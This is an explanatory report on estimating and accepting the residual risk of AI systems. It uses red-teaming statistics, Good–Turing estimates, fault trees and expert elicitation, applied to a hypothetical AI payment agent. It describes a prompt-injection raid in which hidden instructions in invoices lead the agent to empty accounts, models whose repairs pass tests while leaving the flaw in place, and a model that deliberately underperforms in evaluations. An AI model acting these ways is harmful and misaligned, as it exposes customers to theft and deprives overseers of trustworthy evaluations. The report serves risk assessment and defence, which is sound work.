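Suppose the testers get the agent to attempt 200 harmful payments, and only one gets past the two automatic checks and the human reviewer. The company then sends the same 200 payments to each automatic check separately. The fixed rules miss 50, the AI check misses 20, and 15 payments get past both. If the misses were independent, only about five would get past both. The reviewer caught 14 of those 15, so the good overall result depended heavily on one person's attention.

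Graders decide which probes caused a failure, sort the failures into types and rate each one. The automated testing method in *CART* (2026) scores risk by severity, how far the damage could spread, how reliably the failure recurs and how confident the grader is. Sorting by type matters because a high success rate can come from many kinds of failure or from one kind repeated, as *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also grades the campaign itself by how many threat categories it reached, how new its findings were and how many of them experts rejected as false alarms.

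A prompt that causes no failure at first may cause one when it is repeated. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) followed 4,923 prompts that had caused no failure in five tries on one model. When the researchers raised the number of tries to 150, 790 of those prompts, or 16%, caused at least one. On another model, repetition raised the number of prompts known to cause failures from 84 to 290, while the estimated failure rate, measured as the share of unsafe answers, stayed at 0.63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) suggests that even hundreds of tries per input are probably too few to show how likely a model is to misbehave.

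Developers then fix what they can, and testers try again. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs weaknesses in language models. After one round of repairs, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining failures involved complex reasoning or requests that people could reasonably disagree about. Trying to remove these failures typically makes a model refuse many more harmless requests, so the payment company should include ordinary tasks in its retest.

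### What a found failure proves

One unauthorised payment in a test proves that the agent can make one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". A later run of tasks without failures can't overturn that proof, because it only puts an upper bound on how often failures happen. But if testers succeed in 30% of their probes, that rate applies to people who are trying to cause failures, which most customers are not doing.

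The success rate also depends on how many attempts testers count for each goal. If a request has a 1% chance of causing a failure, someone who tries it 392 times has a 98% chance of causing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had a single final attempt. Grading errors also distort the rate. In one of their examples, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

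Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If 2,000 probes cause two real failures, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outcomes will add about 20 false ones.

To turn a found failure into a rate, the company needs to know how often the same situation arises in use, how often the agent then fails, and how often the other safeguards miss the failure:

expected failures = tasks × share of tasks with the situation × chance of failure × chance the other safeguards miss it

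Suppose testers find that the agent sometimes pays twice when two invoices have the same number. The logs show such invoices in one task in 10,000. In repeated simulations, the agent pays twice in 2% of these cases, and the other safeguards miss 5% of the double payments:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 a month

The company should expect about one double payment every ten months, however often the testers triggered one. Past logs are less useful for predicting deliberate attacks, because fraudsters who discover a weakness will create the situation that triggers it. If the share of tasks involving that situation rose to one in 100, the company should expect ten double payments a month.

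In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the test sets.

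A single failure in a fixed set of tests can even be evidence of a lower failure rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 independent prompts should produce about five failures. By Kaur's formula, seeing only one multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate by about seven.

An adversarial testing campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a month without failures. When an expert runs 100 probes, choosing each based on the answer to the previous one, Kaur counts the campaign as one trial. Applying the rule of three to the 100 probes would therefore overstate the evidence. The value of the clean result depends on how likely the campaign was to find a failure if the agent was unsafe, and how likely it was to find one even if the agent was safe.

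Suppose a campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. It finds nothing in the other 10% and 90%, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by:

0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9

If the testers are so persistent that they also find failures in 85% of acceptable agents, the multiplier is only 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5.

Kaur recommends estimating the 90% by trying the procedure on a model known to have the fault. The payment company could give several teams a copy of the agent with one safeguard secretly disabled and count how many notice. The other percentage is harder to estimate because it requires an agent already known to be acceptable. Companies rarely publish even the basic counts. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

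### The Good–Turing estimate

After finding many types of failure, testers need some idea of what they have missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains its use in software testing. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next probe finds a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

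Here f₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once, and n is the number of probes. If 30 types appeared only once in 2,000 probes, the estimate is 30 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%.

This works because any probe in the record can be treated as if it came last. That probe would have revealed a new type only if no other probe had found the same one, which is true of 30 of the 2,000 probes, assuming that each probe reveals at most one type.

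The algebra gives the same answer. If a type has chance p of appearing in any one probe, the chance that n probes all miss it and the next one finds it is:

p(1 − p)^n

Suppose each probe independently finds a given type of failure with probability p. The chance that the first n probes miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that exactly one of the first n probes finds it is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same as p(1 − p)^n when p is small. Added up over all types, p(1 − p)^n gives the chance that the next probe finds something new, and p(1 − p)^(n−1) gives the expected value of f₁ ÷ n, where f₁ is the number of types found exactly once.

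The count of 30 could easily have been five or six higher or lower by chance, which would put the estimate between about 1.2% and 1.8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to facts that appear once in a model's training data, quotes a much looser error bound that holds for any mix of types. For 2,000 probes, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the true value.

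An estimate of 1.5% also doesn't measure how many types remain, how severe they are, or how often customers would encounter them. There could be 150 types that each appear once in 10,000 probes, or 1,500 that each appear once in 100,000.

The method assumes that probes are independent draws from an unchanging source. If developers fix the agent halfway through the campaign, or the testers change their approach, the early results no longer describe the next probe. Graders also have to sort failures consistently. Splitting one type into ten finer ones can raise f₁ even if the agent hasn't changed. False alarms can also raise f₁, because a mistaken finding often looks like a new type. If 20 of the 30 types were grading errors, the estimate should have been 0.5%.

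When testers have found no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. Software testers avoid this problem by counting the parts of a program that their tests reach, so they can still estimate the chance of reaching a new part. *STADS* (2018) developed this approach from the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The approach is hard to apply to a language model because the model runs much the same code whether its answer is harmless or disastrous.

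### When testers learn as they go

Good testers follow up what they find, which violates the assumption of an unchanging source. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies this problem in fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and makes variations of them, so its chance of finding a particular error increases during the campaign. The researchers call the resulting distortion adaptive bias.

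Böhme and his co-authors estimated the chance that the next input would reach new code, which they used as an upper bound on the chance that it would reveal a new error. Estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimated the risk. An engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The researchers developed two new classes of estimators that account for this bias.

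The same thing could happen with the payment agent. Suppose 24 of the 30 types seen once turned up in the first 1,900 probes and the other six in the last 100, after the testers noticed a weak area. The estimate for the whole campaign is still 1.5%, but the testers found a new type in 6% of the last 100 probes.

Good–Turing can also overestimate the chance of a discovery when one test reveals several new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth test enters a rarely used section. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good–Turing's. For the payment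 agent, if only 20 probes had produced the 30 types seen once, the estimate would be 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%.

Adaptive testing is now common for language models, and *CART* reports that it usually produces more failures than replaying fixed cases. But an automated attacker can keep returning to attacks that already work. In the three runs described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacks became 37% to 39% less varied while their success rate rose above its starting level. The decline in variety was smaller after the researchers adjusted for differences in length, and without a comparison group they could not establish its cause. An attacker that narrows its search will find few new types of failure, so f₁ ÷ n will fall even if large areas remain unexplored. The estimate may be accurate for that attacker's next probe but far too low for another attacker's.

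It is still uncertain how well Good–Turing works for language-model failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a few recurring patterns cover most failures within one field of use. It also identifies the missing test, which is to measure how the number of known failure types grows as more failures are recorded. The payment company could measure this from its own records. It could also draw 500 probes at random from a list written before the campaign and apply Good–Turing only to those, while its experts choose the other probes by following their hunches.

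### How much test teams differ

Much of the available evidence on differences between testers comes from AI systems that search software for security flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 configurations of such systems, running each twice. Together they found 265 distinct flaws that outside checks confirmed. The best configuration found 160 of them, and 38 flaws each turned up with only one model. Two runs of the same model also differed, sharing between 35% and 83% of their combined findings, depending on the model.

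Those figures don't include flaws that every system missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) could count some of these because it used 95 flaws that were already known. A single run found, on average, 68% of what the same model found in four. Forty runs by ten models, all given the same background information, together still missed 11 of the 95.

Using different models helped slightly more than repeating the best one. One pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the strongest. Twelve passes by three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the $128 cost of the strongest model's four passes.

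Human teams testing a payment agent may differ by more or less than this, but a company should still expect a single team to miss failures that another would find. If two teams work separately, the company can use the overlap in the failures they find to roughly estimate the total number of failures. That estimate will be too low if the teams have the same training and tools, as it was for incident databases that drew on the same newspapers.

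### From findings to safeguards

Test results are most useful when they show which safeguard to change. Suppose 12 of the 15 payments that got past both automatic checks were first payments to a new recipient. Another AI check might share the same weakness, so the company could instead block the agent from making such payments until the customer confirms them in the banking app. That would stop most of the 12, whatever led the agent to attempt them. If the other three have nothing obvious in common, the company can record their features and alert staff when similar payments appear. It should also monitor the reviewer, who was the last safeguard in all 15 cases.

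*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA connects safeguards to its risk scores. For each safeguard, engineers record whether it makes a harm less frequent, slower to develop or easier to detect. A team can also lower a model's risk category by testing the model under defined conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. Under this rule, if the payment company has tested its agent only on domestic payments below $500, the agent should be unable to make any others.

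Developers may also fix the test case without fixing the weakness. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious software flaws under a range of conditions. The models often added code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place, and some repairs changed how the software behaved. Safeguards for AI agents can have a similar weakness, as Yang's fixed rules did in areas they did not target.

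The company can check for this by withholding some findings from the developers. Suppose testers find 40 failure types and pass on 30. After the repairs, the agent no longer fails on 29 of those 30, but it still fails on six of the ten withheld types. The 40% improvement on the withheld types predicts future failures better than the 97% improvement on the known ones. Once developers learn about the withheld types, the company needs new ones. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test collections for the same reason.

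The fall to 4.3% in *ARES* shows that the repairs worked well when retested with the original method, but a different team might have found more failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says that red teaming can't guarantee complete coverage and advises companies to document what remains uncertain. For the payment agent, that record should include the languages, payment types and attackers that the tests didn't cover.

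### When finding outruns fixing

A failure found in testing remains part of the residual risk until somebody fixes it or removes the power that makes it possible. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find security flaws with its most capable models, has shown how quickly a backlog of unfixed flaws can grow. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the models. It also scans open-source software itself, reports flaws to the projects' maintainers and keeps a public ledger.

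Security company VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings as of 2 November. Only 7,349 were in the ledger, and 217 of those were marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers, about 22 for every one marked fixed. Most of the remaining ledger entries were duplicates or withdrawn findings.

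Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists more fixes for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this total includes any patch that landed after a report, whereas the ledger withholds details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. That probably explains much of the difference. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's figures support only part of VulnCheck's criticism, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

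The backlog has grown even by Anthropic's figures. A message published by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, quotes the dashboard's totals from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals, so the comparison may understate the growth.

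Checking the findings takes longer than producing them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of the ones they reviewed as real. Anthropic acknowledges in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to validate the rest. The service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the checking to them. Anthropic had already sent 3,225 of its reported findings directly to maintainers, and warns that these may include false positives.

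The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, the maintainer had examined 34 of them and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. One project can't establish the error rate for thousands of findings, but it does suggest that the 94.2% may not hold for findings that nobody has reviewed.

The number of unpatched flaws is also a poor measure of harm. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. But somebody still has to judge how dangerous each unpatched flaw is, and false reports take up the same people's time.

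The payment company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If testers confirm 40 failure types a month and developers fix ten, the backlog reaches 360 after a year. The company would do better to move money from testing to repairs, start with the failures that have the largest expected losses, and switch off the affected powers until the fixes are ready. If it only continued testing, the Good–Turing estimate would probably fall as fewer types remained to be found, even though customers were still exposed to the 360 known failure types.

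## Estimating risk from causal models and expert judgement

Testing can only partly show how likely a harm is when it has never happened. Suppose the payment company worries that a criminal gang will hide instructions in thousands of invoices and get the company's agent to empty customers' accounts overnight. The incident log contains no such attack. Testers can measure how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, but not how many gangs will try this. The company can break the attack into steps and estimate each one from data, or from expert judgement where it has no data.

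### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst asks what must have happened just before it, then what must have happened before that, and stops at events whose probability somebody can estimate. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternative causes. If the events are independent:

AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

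In the raid, customers lose money if the agent sends the payments and the checks miss them. The gang might control the agent through hidden instructions (probability 0.1) or an employee's stolen password (probability 0.05). The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If the checks miss such payments 3% of the time, the raid succeeds with probability 0.145 × 0.03, or about 0.0044. But if a failed first try would alert the company, the gang has to choose one method, and its best chance falls to 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003.

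An event tree works forwards from the first event. For example, an invoice with hidden instructions arrives, the agent follows the instructions or ignores them, the checks stop the payments or miss them, and the bank recovers the money or fails to. Each route ends in a different outcome, so the analyst can separate a theft that the bank reverses within an hour from one that ruins people.

Engineers developed these trees for machines whose parts have known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and that an AI system may fail in ways missing from the diagram. It is therefore more practical to treat the model as a single step and analyse the events around it. They also recommend estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as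 exact values.

### A chain of three steps

The company's analysts reduce the raid to three steps and give a range for each:

a gang attempts the raid within a year: 0.1 to 0.5

the agent obeys the hidden instructions: 0.05 to 0.2

the payments clear before anyone stops them: 0.01 to 0.1

Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

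The yearly probability is between one in 20,000 and one in 100. That is a 200-fold range, although no single step was uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

The risk would reach either end of this range only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, an estimate that is too high will often offset one that is too low. In that case, if each estimate is a 90% range and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 23-fold, from roughly 0.00015 to 0.0034. But if one optimistic analyst supplied all three estimates, the errors are probably correlated, and the 200-fold range is more accurate.

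The steps themselves may also depend on one another. The correct formula is:

P(raid) = P(attempt) × P(agent obeys, given an attempt) × P(payments clear, given that the agent obeyed)

Suppose the chance of an attempt is 0.2, and that gangs on average have a 10% chance of fooling the agent and a 3% chance of evading the checks. Multiplying these gives 0.0006 a year. Now suppose one gang in ten is skilled. Skilled gangs fool the agent 55% of the time and evade the checks 21% of the time, while the others manage 5% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 3%, but the chance of doing both is:

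0.1 × 0.55 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.012

The yearly risk is 0.0024, four times higher than the 0.003 that multiplying the averages would have given. More than half of the gangs that fool the agent are skilled ones, and once the agent has obeyed, the payments clear 12% of the time, which is above the analysts' range for the third step. The analysts could have avoided the error by asking how often payments clear after a gang has fooled the agent. Dependence between steps can also reduce risk, for instance if sending more invoices makes the raid both more likely to reach the agent and easier to notice.

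### From test results to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a research workshop, counts it among a small number of publications that have become a foundation for the field. For deliberate misuse, the basic equation is:

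expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first create scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. This gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so they keep only those that are realistic, have happened before, or seem likely to benefit most from AI.

Analysts then split each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate. Finer steps are easier to match with test results and make it clearer where a safeguard would help. But to split a step, analysts have to list the ways of completing it, and the list will leave some out. An expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get into a network might have allowed for the ways missing from the list.

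The third stage estimates a baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The estimate comes from historical rates, past cases and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

Next, they link the steps to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For each step, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The estimates form a curve, so anyone with a new model's benchmark score can read off an estimate without convening the experts again. This is useful when a failure-free record may be out of date within weeks.

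Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from an expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, so the result reflects that person's general optimism or pessimism.

The equation multiplies its four quantities, so small increases in each can greatly increase the expected harm. If ten gangs each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. If AI increased each of the four quantities by half, the expected harm would be about five times as large, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.

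### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The steps came from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.

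With the best AI scores available in October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The estimate rose further for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. Amateur phishing had the largest increase at the 2025 level. No single factor explained the increases across the nine models, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

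These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

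On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters on a standard benchmark, so using simulated experts is a reasonable idea. But researchers can check those forecasts against known answers, and nobody has comparable answers for how much crime to expect from an AI system with a given benchmark score.

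The use of simulated experts may also explain why estimated risk fell in two models, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The rationale given for their estimates was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, and a narrower range can lower the average by leaving out rare, expensive attacks. For example, if an attack costs $1 million nine times in ten and $20 million the tenth time, the average is $2.9 million. An estimator who considers only the usual case will report $1 million, and the risk will seem to have fallen.

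The phishing result has a different weakness, which is that phishing works by deceiving people and neither benchmark tests deception. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers. They also ran the models more than a year ago, and AI may have improved since then.

Their estimates are also closer to inherent risk than to residual risk, because the researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For a company with strong safeguards, this could greatly lower the estimate, but not if the attacker can use a freely downloadable model instead.

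### Structured expert elicitation

Asking experts for probabilities is an established practice. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses it for power plants. Structured elicitation is a form of this practice designed to limit known errors of judgement.

The organiser first selects people with different backgrounds, because people with the same training may share blind spots. For the raid, the panel might include a fraud investigator, a security engineer, a banker and someone who studies AI agents. Murray and colleagues used a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert begins alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. For every quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and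 how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The panel then discusses its disagreements, each expert privately revises their estimates, and the organiser combines them.

An organiser can also score the experts on questions whose answers are already known. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the right answer. If only 10 do, the expert's ranges are too narrow, and the organiser can widen them or give that expert less weight.

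Murray and colleagues used simple calibration exercises as practice but weighted their experts equally. They had no known answers about AI and crime to score the experts against, so they checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of themselves. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of the expert's ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The whole panel could also agree on a wrong estimate, which this check would not detect.

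How the organiser combines the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. If one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.05, roughly half the higher estimate, and the lower estimate barely affects it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01. Drawing equally often from each expert's answers, as Murray and colleagues do, has the same effect as taking the ordinary average.

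### How accurate experts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The tournament's 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers.

Participants underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so an organiser can't correct the forecasts by assuming that participants generally expect too little change.

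Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, which is good evidence for using a panel. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relationship with views on long-term risks, so a good forecasting record is little help in deciding which of two experts to believe about a catastrophe.

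### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can sometimes measure a step instead of asking experts about it. In many biological weapons scenarios, one step is an untrained person doing laboratory work with help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in a randomised trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025.

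The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory methods. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

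The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI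 model.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes predictions that 77 forecasters made before the results were known.

| Completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
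| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups are uncertain. Experts had underestimated AI's progress on tests in the 2022 tournament, but here they overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Estimating harm from benchmark scores requires accurate judgements of both.

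The trial doesn't show how much risk later models pose. It was too small to rule out an important effect even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models have also changed. Participants struggled with one task partly because the AI often gave them wrong DNA sequences, an error that newer specialised systems make less often. People may also become better at using AI. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine.

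The trial also covered only part of the route to harm. It gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and it didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI helped novices substantially with biology problems on a computer, and that novices using AI did better than experts on several benchmarks. The obstacle in the laboratory may therefore be practical skill, which AI could later help with through better images, demonstrations or automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's result as a worst case.

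Measuring one step can still change the overall estimate. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% for a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the original estimate. This would make sense if about a third of the original 0.3% depended on novices' success, since 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%. The rest could come from other routes, such as laboratory accidents, which the question included.

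### Whether to use numbers

Numbers make it easier to see what an estimate assumes. If two analysts both call the raid "unlikely", they may not realise that one means 1% and the other 0.01%. If they estimate each step in the chain, they can find the step they disagree about and look for evidence on it. The chain also helps them decide what to measure first. In the raid, the third step has the widest range. If the company planted false payments and found that 3% cleared, the range of the overall estimate would shrink from 200-fold to 20-fold (0.00015 to 0.003). Measuring the second step exactly would only reduce it to 50-fold.

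Numerical predictions are also useful because they can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage doesn't rise, somebody has to review the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. But attackers, defenders and AI all change at once, so even a clear rise or fall in cybercrime may have several explanations.

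Critics worry that people will treat a guess as a measurement. The midpoint of the raid estimate on a logarithmic scale is about 0.0007, and a manager who sees only that figure could easily think the company knows the risk to one significant digit. Reporting the full range reduces this danger, as do Wisakanto and colleagues' broad bands. But the range is built from judgements about each step, and in the skilled-gang example the true figure for the third step was above the top of its range. The estimate is more trustworthy for comparing two safeguards against the same raid than for showing that the raid's probability is below a fixed limit, because many of the errors affect both options equally.

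Missing scenarios are harder to account for. The nine cyberattack models are biased towards attacks that have happened before, and they assign no probability to ways of succeeding that the researchers left out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that their method probably underestimates harm when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. An analyst could add an allowance for unknown routes with little evidence for its size, but leaving it out assumes that it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

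One error could also affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates that use its benchmark scores will be too low. If there is a 20% chance that this has happened, and the true risk would then be ten times the original estimate, the expected risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times that estimate. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to matter more than any other number in their models.

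In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. They argue that AI should do the same, but that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about how a model will behave. The payment company can still set a fixed limit outside the model, such as a spending cap that the bank enforces. But even with a cap of $500 a day on each account, theft from 10,000 accounts could total $5 million in one day.

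## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

More evidence would narrow the payment company's estimate of how likely an overnight raid is, but the company would still need an acceptance criterion to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Older industries have set a numerical limit on risk, required every reasonable reduction, or compared a new system's risk with that of the system it replaces.

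### Numerical limits

American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, as Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The limit for a large release of radioactivity is one in a million. France has a stricter limit for core damage, one in 100,000. Limits like these still permit accidents, since a hundred reactors that each just met the American limit would average about one core-damage accident a century.

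*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death. The upper limit is one in 1,000 for any large group of workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Most industries do far better than the upper limits. In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

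Meeting a limit doesn't always make a risk acceptable. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, below even the lowest of HSE's figures. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some of the deaths happened in rented homes where landlords had saved money by skipping cheap safety checks and left their tenants to bear the risk.

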